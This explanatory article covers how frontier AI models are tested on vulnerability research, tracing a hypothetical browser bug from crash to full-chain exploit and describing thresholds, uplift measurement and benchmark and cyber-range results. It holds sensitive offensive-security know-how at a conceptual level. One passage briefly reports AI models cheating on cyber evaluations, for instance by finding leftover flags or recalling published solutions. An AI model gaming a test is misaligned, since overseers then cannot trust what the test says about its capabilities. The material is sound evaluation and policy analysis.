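# Vulnerability research by frontier AI models: finding bugs, building exploits and evaluating cyber uplift

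## How a software bug becomes a working attack

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), the language model GPT-5.6 Sol researched the security of browsers and other heavily protected software for days at a time. It found real bugs and parts of exploits, but did not turn them into a full-chain exploit, a working attack that defeats every layer of protection between the attacker and the goal.

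Vulnerability research is the search for vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that let someone break a security rule the software should enforce, such as the rule that a web page may not read the files on a visitor's computer. An exploit is a working method for using a vulnerability to break such a rule, typically by making the victim's machine run code of the attacker's choosing. Both attackers and defenders do this work, and software companies pay for it. Google, for example, offers $10,000 for the first working exploit against certain flaws in the JavaScript engine of its Chrome browser, even if the flaws are already public. Lee and Brumley (2026) report this in *EXPLOITBENCH*, a benchmark that grades how far a model gets from a known bug towards running its own code.

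Browsers are written largely in C++, which leaves the programmer responsible for keeping each piece of data inside its own region of memory. A program that writes past the end of that region corrupts other data. *The V8 Sandbox* (2024), written by the developers of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, reports that every Chrome exploit caught in real attacks from 2021 to 2023 began with memory corruption in the process that displays web pages. In 60% of those cases, the flaw was in V8 itself.

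### One invented bug, from suspicion to full chain

Suppose a JavaScript engine has a routine that rounds every number in a list. The routine reads the list's length once, before it starts on the entries. Some entries are not plain numbers, and the engine has to run code supplied by the web page to convert them. That code can shorten the list while the routine is still running, and the routine then writes into memory that no longer belongs to the list. (The V8 developers use a simplified bug of the same kind to explain their defences, and note that this exact pattern has mostly disappeared.) A researcher reading the source notices that the routine doesn't check the length again. This is only a suspicion so far, because a check elsewhere in the engine may catch the problem, or no web page may be able to run the routine under the conditions that trigger the bug.

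The researcher writes a web page that tries to trigger the suspected bug, and the browser tab crashes. The crash is evidence that something goes wrong in code any website can reach, but it may be harmless. Chromium's *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues* state that "most crashes do not indicate vulnerabilities". This is because Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome, deliberately stops itself when memory runs out or another exceptional condition occurs.

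Next, the researcher cuts the page down to a few lines that trigger the same fault every time in the version of the browser that ordinary people use. The result is a proof of concept, which a maintainer can act on. Some candidates also fail at this step because the crash appears only in a special test build or depends on timing that nobody can reproduce.

The researcher traces the crash to its root cause, the length that the routine read too early, to learn what an attacker could control. In the example, the page can set how far past the end the write lands, but the value written is always a whole number. The analysis often shows that the bug is only a nuisance, for instance because the stray access always touches the same useless spot. Chromium gives its lowest severity rating to a stray read of a single byte that the attacker cannot control.

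To get more than a crash from the bug, the researcher has to control what the stray write hits. They arrange memory so that a second list lies just behind the first and the write changes the number that records the second list's length. The engine then treats that list as far longer than it is, so the page's script can read and change whatever lies behind it, as often as the attacker wants. A controlled ability of this kind is called an exploit primitive. OpenAI, describing what GPT-5.6 Sol found in Chromium and Firefox, called primitives "the building blocks of an exploit". If memory is laid out differently on the next run, though, the write hits something else and the tab crashes again. Even when the primitive works, V8 confines it to the engine's own data.

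An attacker who can read and change memory must still redirect the processor to their own instructions to run code. To do that, they need to know where things are in memory and, in V8, have a way past the barrier that confines memory corruption to one region. If they succeed, they control the renderer, the process that displays the page. Chromium rates this as high severity, one level below the top, because the renderer runs inside a sandbox that restricts its access to files, devices and other programs.

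Escaping the sandbox normally takes another vulnerability in a part of the system with more privileges, such as the main browser process or the kernel (the core of the operating system). A compromised renderer can send forged messages to the main process, which an ordinary web page cannot do, and this exposes more code to attack. But the attacker has to take the second bug through all the same stages as the first, and can use it here only if the renderer can reach it.

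Joined together, these pieces form a full chain, which lets a web page take over the machine of whoever opens it, with at least that user's rights. Chromium rates a full chain critical but gives the individual bugs lower ratings. Joining the pieces can fail because every link must work on the same version of the software and leave the program stable enough for the next link to run. If each of three links worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work only about half the time.

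The division of effort between these stages varies, but one human case is well documented. Project Zero (2026), Google's in-house team of vulnerability researchers, built a chain against Google's Pixel 9 phone and published estimates of the time it took. One researcher found a flaw in an audio decoder in under two days, and another found a flaw in a driver, the software through which the system operates a piece of hardware, in less than one. Turning the decoder flaw into an exploit took eight person-weeks, and a basic exploit for the driver took three weeks. The search times exclude roughly three weeks of preparation for the decoder search and about four weeks spent building the tool for analysing drivers. Even with that work included, exploitation took more time, and this was a short chain of only two bugs. A working chain may still need changes to run on another device. When Project Zero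 (2026) moved its decoder exploit to the Pixel 10, most of the changes were recalculated positions within the new phone's version of the decoder library.

### Hardening, and why most crashes stay crashes

Hardening means adding protections that make bugs harder to exploit without removing them. Address randomisation, for example, places a program's code and data at different locations each time it starts. An attacker who can overwrite a pointer (a stored memory address) then does not know what to write, and usually has to find a way to leak an address first. On the Pixel 9, the kernel's version of this defence did not work because of a problem known since 2016. Project Zero estimated that a working version would have added about six weeks to the driver exploit, and said the team might then have given up on it. The decoder process also lacked a filter on the requests it could make to the kernel.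 Such a filter would have added at least another person-month of work.

The sandbox inside V8, Chromium's JavaScript engine, replaces raw addresses in the engine's data with offsets from the start of a reserved region, so a corrupted value can only point elsewhere in that region. References to anything outside go through a table that the attacker cannot edit from within. The design notes in Chromium's *V8 Sandbox* assume that the attacker can already change any memory inside the region. The sandbox is meant to make even that strong primitive insufficient, so that the attacker also needs a separate flaw in the sandbox itself.

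Developers can also limit an attack by splitting a program into processes with different rights, which is called privilege separation. Chromium runs web content in low-privilege processes called renderers and, where it can, gives different websites different renderers. According to Chromium's published threat model, an attacker who fully controls one renderer should still be unable to read another site's cookies or passwords, turn on the microphone without permission or open local files. The document also lists gaps, including that only some sites get their own process on Android.

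None of these layers is free of bugs. In *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection*, Bars, Bernhard and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who already controlled the memory inside V8's sandbox and found 19 security bugs that let such an attacker out. Hardening increases the number of things an attacker has to get right, and Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) measured its effect on AI models directly in *ExploitGym*. They gave models known vulnerabilities with the standard defences off, then repeated the successful attempts with the defences on. Against V8, the successes of Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model from Anthropic, fell from 38 to 17, and those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 27 to 3. The target was the engine running on its own, so none of these successes was a takeover of a complete browser.

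Most crashes never become working attacks. In many, the program stops itself deliberately. Others happen when a program follows an empty pointer to a fixed address that is useless to an attacker, and Chromium does not treat these as security bugs. In others, the attacker controls neither the memory location nor the value, or a defence rules out the whole class of bug. Chromium's MiraclePtr mechanism, for example, should prevent attackers from exploiting many bugs in which a program uses memory it has already released. On Apple devices, a single extra bounds check blocked the decoder flaw that had been used to compromise the Pixel 9, and Project Zero had found no way to exploit it there.

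A bug may be dangerous even if it has only been seen to cause crashes. Dolby, which makes the decoder, wrote in its advisory that the most commonly observed result on devices other than Android mobile devices was a media player crashing or restarting. Project Zero replied that this is true of even the most severe memory bugs, and that security teams therefore rate a bug by the most an attacker could achieve with it. In one *ExploitGym* case, GPT-5.4 received an input that tripped an internal check in a test build of V8 but produced only a benign error in the release build. The model identified the underlying flaw and used it to achieve code execution with address randomisation and the sandboxes switched off, but could not do so once they were switched back on. A crash is therefore a lead to investigate, and OpenAI counted crashes this way in its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol.

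### Unknown and known flaws, remote and local attacks

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about, so no fix exists. An n-day is one that someone has already disclosed or fixed, but it remains dangerous on every system whose owner has not installed the update. With an n-day, the attacker does not have to find the bug, and any fix shows which lines were wrong. The attacker must still work through the later stages, from root cause to full chain, unless someone has published an exploit.

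Updates can take a long time to arrive. Project Zero reported the decoder flaw to Dolby in June 2025 and published it on 15 October. Samsung was the first phone maker to ship a fix, in November, 139 days after the report. Pixel phones got theirs on 5 January 2026, 82 days after the flaw was published. A model that can only exploit known flaws could still do harm in that time if it works faster than the updates spread.

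The Pixel 9 chain also shows the difference between remote compromise and local privilege escalation. In a remote compromise, an attacker with no foothold on the machine gets code running on it from outside. In local privilege escalation, an attacker whose code already runs on the machine with few rights gains more. In the chain Project Zero (2026) described, the decoder flaw gave code execution in a restricted media process, and the driver flaw led from there to the kernel. The phone decodes incoming audio messages before anyone opens them, so the owner did not have to click on anything. A kernel exploit on its own is a serious finding, but an attacker still needs another way onto the device to use it.

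### The model, the agent and the harness

A language model by itself produces text. To do vulnerability research, it has to be able to read source code, compile a program, run it, examine the crash and try again. An agent is a model that works in such a loop, issuing a command, receiving the result and choosing the next command. The harness is the software around the model that makes this possible. It supplies tools, stores notes when the work exceeds what the model can hold at once, runs several attempts in parallel and returns feedback. The harness OpenAI used for GPT-5.6 Sol could pursue many lines of investigation over long periods. It also had a verifier that separately checked whether the model's claimed results were real.

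Lee and Brumley used 41 known V8 bugs to test how much the harness contributes. In their basic set-up, every model had the same six tools and at most 300 turns, each consisting of one round of reasoning and one tool call. GPT-5.5 built primitives inside the engine on 13 bugs. When the harness also prompted the model when it got stuck or stopped early, that number rose to 22. The same prompting reduced the number for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical errors. With OpenAI's own command-line tool as the harness, GPT-5.5 achieved code execution on one bug, which it had not done in either of the other set-ups.

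These effects are large, but the choice of model mattered more at the top end. Mythos Preview reached code execution on 18 bugs in the basic set-up. Still, a model's failure in one harness is weaker evidence of inability than it looks. OpenAI describes its own capability results as a lower bound because longer runs or different scaffolding (another word for the harness) could bring out more capability.

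### An exploit is not yet an operation

Even a full chain that works perfectly only gets an attacker's code running on a machine at one moment. To steal a company's data, the attacker also has to choose the right people to target and deliver the exploit to them. After that, the attacker has to stay hidden from security software, keep access when the machine restarts (persistence), and move on to the computers that hold the data. Much of this depends more on planning and discretion than on knowledge of memory layouts.

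Evaluators therefore test these skills separately. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, describes separate tasks for vulnerability research and exploitation, for evading detection, and for carrying out a whole attack. GPT-5.6 Sol's average success rate was 91% on the vulnerability research and exploitation tasks and 56% on the evasion tasks. The two sets of tasks may not be equally hard, so the gap only suggests that the model is weaker at evasion. But Irregular also found the model limited in orchestrating attacks and in operational security, which means avoiding actions that would reveal the attacker.

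An attack does not always need a full chain of exploits. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak defences if it already had access to the network and was told to attack.

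## How a cyber-uplift evaluation is built

A cyber-uplift evaluation measures how much more an attacker could achieve with a particular model than with the other means available. Developers usually start by describing the harm they fear (the threat model) and setting the capability level at which that harm becomes more likely (the threshold). They then run quick tests to estimate whether the model has reached that level, and a harder test meant to show that it falls short of the next one. Outside organisations run their own tests, and the developer decides which safeguards the model needs.

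### From a feared outcome to a threshold

A threat model specifies an attacker, a target and the steps between them. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes how its member AI developers write one. They start from the worst outcomes, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, and look at precedents like the destructive NotPetya malware of 2017. They then trace the steps an attacker has to take and look for bottlenecks, where most attackers fail and a model's help would matter most. In the Pixel 9 case the bottleneck was building the exploits, so a test of bug-finding alone would have missed it.

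OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be new, meaning that the same attacker could not have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021. A model that helps criminals write better phishing emails could do real damage and still fall outside the policy.

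Nobody can measure the probability of such a catastrophe directly, so most developers base their thresholds on what a model can do. The Forum's members consider capability a better guide to risk than training compute, and easier to measure than risk itself.

### What High and Critical require

OpenAI has two cyber thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do this by "automating" either whole attacks on fairly well-protected targets or the work of finding and exploiting flaws that would be useful in real attacks.

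OpenAI's Critical threshold also has two clauses, and meeting either one is sufficient. The first requires a model equipped with tools to "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" across "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". The second requires a model to "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given "only a high level desired goal".

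Almost every word of the first clause excludes something:

| Wording | What it requires | What would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| "functional zero-day exploits" | The model finds an unknown flaw and builds a working exploit for it | A crash, a primitive, or an exploit for a published flaw |
| "all severity levels" | The exploits include the most damaging kind | Exploits for minor flaws only |
| "many" | Success across a range of systems, with no number given | A full chain against a single browser |
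| "hardened real-world critical systems" | Real, well-protected products on which a lot depends | Puzzles, test networks, neglected software |
| "without human intervention" | The model carries the work through itself | An expert chooses the lead to pursue or repairs the exploit |

The second clause doesn't include the words "many" or "zero-day", so a model could in principle meet it by using stolen passwords and badly configured servers, if the plan was new and the target well defended.

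The High threshold is vaguer. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) explains it as the ability to develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or to "meaningfully assist" complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. The second half is looser than the formal definition, which refers to automating operations. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the formal definition for focusing on automation, because models might greatly increase what human attackers can do well before they automate anything. It also describes the bar for Critical as extremely high.

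OpenAI has since reported, in its *Safety overview* (3 September 2026), that its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, meets the Critical threshold. The company explained this as meaning that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". That is a weaker condition than "without human intervention" read literally, because people could still choose the targets and set up the tools.

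### Where other developers draw the line

The Forum found two ideas in most of its members' thresholds: a model that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that carries out whole attacks by itself. The Forum lists Anthropic's threshold as the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", with chains of zero-day exploits, complex malware and large, hard-to-detect intrusions as examples. Google DeepMind's first cyber level applies to a model that gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

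Both of these count help to a human attacker, which OpenAI's Critical threshold does not. Anthropic names abilities that a tester could look for, while Google DeepMind names a consequence and leaves testers to work out which abilities would cause it. The Forum's most recent examples date from 2025, so the wording it lists for Anthropic may no longer be the rule Anthropic applies. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, early versions of Anthropic's policy tied each capability level to safeguards that the company had to have in place, and version 3.0 of February 2026 changed the policy substantially. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

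The other members set different thresholds. A model crosses Amazon's if it would enable a moderately skilled person to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation, beyond what public tools allow. One of Meta's thresholds is the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them. A model that works well only with a trained person's help might cross Amazon's threshold but stay below OpenAI's Critical threshold.

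The Forum acknowledges that its members have not agreed on what "significant" uplift or state-of-the-art security means. It also leaves open how to count many small gains. Most of the thresholds do not distinguish between a model that helps each of ten thousand novices a little and one that helps a single group a great deal. Few of the thresholds deal with highly skilled, well-funded attackers, who could do the most harm.

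### Uplift as a difference

Uplift is a comparison between two outcomes. For an attacker who either succeeds or fails at some task, it is

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without the model).

The direct way to measure uplift is a trial with people. Suppose researchers recruit 60 volunteers with basic security training and give each a week to build a working exploit for a known flaw in a test copy of a server program. All may use the web and ordinary security tools, and half, chosen at random, also get the model with its refusals removed. If 12 of the 30 with the model succeed and 6 of the 30 without it do, the uplift is 40% − 20% = 20 percentage points. The researchers assign the model at random because volunteers who asked for it might be more skilled to begin with.

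A result like that would be inconclusive, because with 30 people in each group the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +43 points, which includes zero. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about +11 to +29 points.

The measured uplift also depends on what the control group has. If it had an older model and 10 of its 30 members succeeded, the new model's uplift would be only about 7 points. Both figures would be correct, but the first measures what AI adds to an attacker's abilities, while the second measures what releasing this particular model adds. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 measures the former.

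Success rates can also hide gains in speed. An expert who succeeds with or without the model, but needs four weeks with it instead of eight, shows no uplift by the formula. A trial meant to cover experts has to record time as well as success.

### Testing the model alone

Developers rarely run such trials. The Forum lists more than 40 public documents on cyber evaluations, but only two, both from 2024, include an uplift study. Recruiting hundreds of people with the right skills is slow and expensive, and OpenAI cites its frequent releases as a reason to rely on automated tests. Most evaluations therefore give the task to the model alone.

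Evaluators have to infer uplift from such a test. If a model completes an attack by itself 30% of the time, and a novice without the model would succeed 1% of the time, then a novice who hands the job to the model gains at least 29 percentage points. This assumes that the novice can get the model without its safeguards, run it in a comparable harness, and attack a target as exposed as the one in the test.

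A model that fails alone may still provide uplift. It may find the bug that a skilled exploit writer needs, and the pair could succeed where neither would separately. The complaint about the word "automating" applies most strongly here, since a test of the model alone cannot detect this kind of help. A model can also succeed alone but add almost nothing, for example because somebody has already published a working exploit for the same flaw.

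OpenAI's automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, are proxies that measure something easier to test than the threshold itself. For each test, OpenAI sets an indicative threshold in advance, a score at which the model may have reached the level in question. For High, OpenAI gave the GPT-5.6 models capture-the-flag challenges, constructed puzzles solved by retrieving a hidden string, and CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications. For Critical, it listed only VulnLMP, its name for the multi-day research on browsers and other protected software. It also ran three benchmarks without thresholds to compare the models with one another.

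Outside testers add different tasks and a different set-up. Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol in its own harness, so a fault in OpenAI's harness would not have affected Irregular's results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran simulated attacks on networks and warned that these networks were simpler and smaller than real ones. Such tests are less independent than they could be, because OpenAI decides under its own framework whether a release warrants them.

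### The settings that move a score

Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability. OpenAI commits to testing what the attacker in the threat model could extract, using the strongest settings, the best available harness and a version of the model that rarely refuses. If OpenAI planned to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the tests should also include further training, because attackers could retrain the model themselves.

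Refusals can change a score completely. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a model for vetted security professionals, completed 95% of the tasks in a test called RemoteExploitBench, while GPT-6 Astra, running under an access programme for defenders, refused every one. Astra's zero reflects its safeguards and doesn't show whether it could have done the tasks. To account for refusals in one of its biology tests, OpenAI also counts them as correct answers, which raised GPT-5.4's score from 65% to 83.8%. The true score presumably lies between the two.

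Access to source code makes a task easier, and whether an evaluation should provide it depends on the threat model. In CVE-Bench, OpenAI withheld both the source and any description of the flaw, so the model had to probe the application from outside, as someone attacking a company's private website would. VulnLMP supplies the source, which is realistic for Chromium and Firefox because anyone can download their code.

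The tools and feedback available also matter. In the capture-the-flag challenges, the model worked on a Linux machine with common attack tools installed. An attacker can build a verifier like VulnLMP's around a private copy of a browser, but gets much less feedback from someone else's server.

A model usually solves more challenges when it has more time or can produce more tokens (small pieces of text). OpenAI therefore plots some scores against the number of tokens, and reports results on the *ExploitGym* benchmark under limits of two and six hours. A score under a short limit may understate what a patient attacker could achieve. Practical problems also meant that OpenAI could run only 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 challenges, so its percentage is not comparable with one from the full set.

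### Repeated attempts

The number of attempts often changes a score more than any other setting. If a model has probability p of solving a task in one attempt, its probability of solving it at least once in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The term (1 − p)^k is the probability that all k attempts fail. With p = 5%, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, in ten attempts and about 92% in fifty. A model that rarely succeeds on a single attempt can therefore be very likely to succeed at least once if an attacker can make fifty.

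The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success. In practice, attempts often fail for the same reason. If a model misunderstands how a program manages memory, its tenth attempt may fail just as its first did. It is also a mistake to put an average into the formula when tasks differ in difficulty. A model that always solves one task in twenty and never solves the rest has a success rate of 5% even after ten attempts, but the formula would give about 40%.

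Evaluators report both the share of tasks a model solves at least once and its average success rate. Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios, or 64%, with an average success rate of 28%. The higher figure is closer to what a persistent attacker could achieve, while the average is more relevant to an attacker who gets one chance.

For CVE-Bench, OpenAI used pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt, averaged over three runs. It reasoned that a model that succeeds consistently costs less to use and is more likely to evade defences that look for many attempts. Outside a laboratory, a failed exploit may crash the target and alert its owner. Pass@k, which counts a success in any of k attempts, is therefore suitable at large k for measuring the threat from an attacker who can practise on a private copy, but it overstates the danger to a live, well-monitored system.

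### Why a pass and a failure carry different weight

A model that passes a proxy test has the skills the test requires but has not necessarily reached High, because puzzles and small web applications are easier than the operations in the definition. OpenAI can still reasonably treat such a model as High. If OpenAI is wrong, unnecessary safeguards will inconvenience legitimate users.

A rule-out is a judgement, based on tests, that a model's capability is below a threshold. The evidence for it is the model's failure on those tests, and failure has more possible explanations than success. The model may lack the ability, or the harness may be poor, the budget too small or the attempts too few. If a model has a 5% chance of producing a full exploit chain in any one campaign, twenty independent campaigns would all fail 36% of the time, but an attacker who ran a hundred would almost certainly get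 an exploit. A mistaken rule-out is also more serious than a mistaken rule-in, because the model is then released with safeguards designed for a weaker one.

OpenAI's task is easier than this suggests because its Critical threshold concerns the ability to break "many" hardened systems. Suppose evaluators test a model on five representative hardened programs. If the model could break half of such programs, it would fail on all five only 3% of the time. If it could break one in ten, it would fail on all five 59% of the time. Failing on all five is therefore good evidence that the model can't break hardened software in general, but only weak evidence that it can't do so occasionally. The Critical threshold concerns the general ability, but an occasional success would be enough for someone who needs to break into a single system.

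OpenAI ruled out Critical capability for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model produced no working exploit of critical severity in any tested project "in standard configurations". This is direct evidence on the first clause of Critical but much weaker evidence on the second, since a new plan of attack may not need a zero-day. The nearest evidence on the second clause comes from the simulated networks, but the AISI concluded from them only that Sol could attack small, weakly defended ones. OpenAI also ruled out Critical capability for Terra and Luna, the two smaller models in the family, because they had scored lower on proxy tests such as the capture-the-flag set. This is sensible as long as the models would rank in the same order on the harder test.

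### The decision on safeguards

Results go to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders. The group can determine whether a model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper study. It recommends safeguards to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision, and a board committee oversees the process. A model rated High needs protections against misuse before release and tighter security during development. For a model rated Critical, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards and security would be adequate.

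Astra was the first test of that rule. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It tightened its controls because the tests had failed to show that Astra was below that level, before concluding that Astra had reached it. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue.

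In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August, eleven days after the Astra announcement, that OpenAI was still rewriting the document. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from the same day, described new isolation and monitoring requirements. The company estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

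OpenAI then released Astra broadly on 3 September, but at first limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers. In November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical and released it to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI responded to both ratings with stricter controls and restricted access, but still released the models.

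## Capture-the-flag challenges and simulated networks

OpenAI's two tests for High capability are capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges and CVE-Bench. Both use targets prepared in advance, as do AISI's simulated company networks. Such tests are easy to repeat and score, so they are useful for comparing models as long as the models still fail some of them.

### How a challenge is made and scored

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a small system with a deliberate flaw and a hidden string of text, the flag, that only someone who exploits the flaw should be able to read. Suppose a designer builds a website for private notes. Each note has a number, which appears in the page's address, and the designer leaves out the check that the person requesting a note is its owner. The administrator's note, number 1, contains "flag{blue-heron-4821}". The designer solves the challenge once to confirm that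 it works, then gives players the site's address and tells them to find the flag.

A model might open an account, write a note and see that its note is number 57. It would then ask for note 1, read the flag and submit it. A script awards one point only if the submitted text matches the correct flag. Because scoring is automatic and a model is very unlikely to guess the flag, evaluators can run hundreds of attempts without supervision.

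The player in this example has advantages that a researcher studying a browser does not. Someone has already shown that the site has an exploitable flaw, the site is small enough to explore in minutes, and finding the flag immediately confirms success. In research on real software, much of the effort goes into leads that turn out to be worthless.

OpenAI sorts its challenges into five categories. The notes site is a simple web challenge, but in OpenAI's web challenges the player has to run code on the server to reach the flag. In reverse-engineering challenges, the player takes apart a supplied program to find its weakness. In binary and network exploitation ("pwn"), the player has to find an input that subverts a running program. This category is the closest of the five to the memory corruption in browser attacks. In cryptography challenges, encryption protects the flag. A miscellaneous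 category covers everything else.

Automatic scoring has two drawbacks. A model that finds the flaw but cannot exploit it gets the same zero as a model that finds nothing. A correct flag also doesn't show how the model obtained it. The model may have found the flag in a file that the challenge's author forgot to delete or, since OpenAI used publicly available challenges, remembered a published solution. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating behaviour in all its evaluations of cyber capability. Evaluators therefore need to check how a model obtained a flag before treating it as evidence of skill.

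### OpenAI's old and new challenges

In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on the company's original set of challenges. In November, it reported 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. By the time OpenAI tested GPT-5.6, its models reliably solved most of that set, so the company replaced it with 63 challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved, even with a lot of computing power. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on the new set.

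These three scores are not directly comparable. OpenAI chose the 63 challenges in the new set because a particular model had failed them, so GPT-5.3-Codex would do badly on them regardless of its score on the old set. The rise from 76% to 96.7% probably understates the progress between the two models, since the later model faced harder problems.

Selecting challenges that a model failed also has a smaller effect in the other direction, because some of those failures are bad luck. Suppose a model solves a challenge on 30% of attempts, and the evaluators keep every challenge that it fails four times in a row. They would keep this one 24% of the time, and the same model would then solve it on 30% of new attempts without having improved. Such luck could explain part of a later model's score, but hardly 96.7%, because a challenge that GPT-5.3-Codex could solve reliably would almost never have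 passed the filter.

All three GPT-5.6 models exceeded OpenAI's indicative threshold for High. Terra, the middle model, scored between GPT-5.5 and Sol, and Luna, the smallest, scored between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Scores on the new set therefore still separated the weaker models, but Sol's 96.7% was only the equivalent of about two challenges short of a perfect score.

### CVE-Bench

CVE-Bench is named after the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, in which each entry has a CVE number. The 34 tasks that OpenAI ran use web applications such as content-management systems, online shops, AI software, monitoring tools and mail servers.

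The model got a general description of its goal but no source code. The benchmark calls this the zero-day setting. In the one-day setting, the model also receives a description of the flaw. "Zero-day" here refers only to what the model is told, since the flaws are n-days and may appear in its training data.

OpenAI's security experts considered these flaws "relatively straightforward", and the GPT-5.6 models did slightly better on them than their predecessors. CVE-Bench is reasonable evidence of how well models can attack ordinary websites with known kinds of weakness, but it doesn't test whether they can get through a browser's layers of protection.

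### AISI's expert tasks

AISI grades its CTF tasks by difficulty, from tasks for people without technical expertise up to expert level. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts. OpenAI reports that its models GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.0% ± 11.6% and 95.0% ± 9.8% in AISI's tests. The two ranges overlap, so Sol's lead is less certain than the averages suggest. Sol's range also extends beyond 100%, because symmetric error margins are unreliable when a model rarely fails.

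To measure how fast models were improving, AISI recorded or estimated how long a human expert would need for each task in its "narrow cyber suite", a set of self-contained problems. It then calculated each model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in expert time, that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

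Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than this trend predicted, and the suite could no longer measure them properly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours and that only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth when AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI needs tasks on which a model succeeds less than 80% of the time to calculate its horizon, and without the token limit there were too few. It kept the limit so that it could still compare models, and acknowledged that this understates what they can do.

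### Simulated company networks

Even a hard CTF challenge usually tests one skill at a time. A cyber range is a simulated network of computers and services that tests whether a model can combine skills to carry an attack from initial access to a distant goal.

AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. This takes 32 steps, which include mapping the network, stealing login details and moving from one machine to the next. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the scoring, which groups the steps into nine milestones so that a model gets credit for completing part of the attack. The harness is a simple loop of reasoning and action on Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security tools.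 A run can use up to 100 million tokens, and the harness condenses earlier work so that the model can continue.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 of 10. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10 attempts, while AISI reports 3 of 10.

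Because each model had only ten attempts, that small discrepancy matters. Two equally good models would differ by 7 to 2 or more about 7% of the time, and by 7 to 3 or more about 18% of the time. Sol is probably better than GPT-5.5 on this range, but the completion counts alone are fairly weak evidence of it.

A completion rate can also exaggerate an improvement. Suppose each of the 32 steps succeeded with the same probability p and any failure ended the run. The model would then finish with probability p^32. Finishing 2 runs in 10 would correspond to a success rate of about 95% per step, and finishing 7 in 10 to about 99%. Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often try again, but the calculation shows how a modest gain in reliability per step can greatly increase the completion rate.

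The range "Doing Life" has 23 steps and somewhat better protection, including antivirus software on every machine. Sol never completed it but reached step 21 in 3 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 got that far in 1 of 10. AISI considers the two ranges similar in overall difficulty, even though Sol completed the other one in most attempts. A couple of steps that a model cannot get past are enough to reduce its completion rate to zero.

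For the same reason, a failure may be weak evidence about the skill a range was meant to test. AISI built "Cooling Tower" to simulate an attack on operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes. Mythos Preview at first got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems, so its failure didn't show whether it could attack industrial systems. The newer version of the model completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

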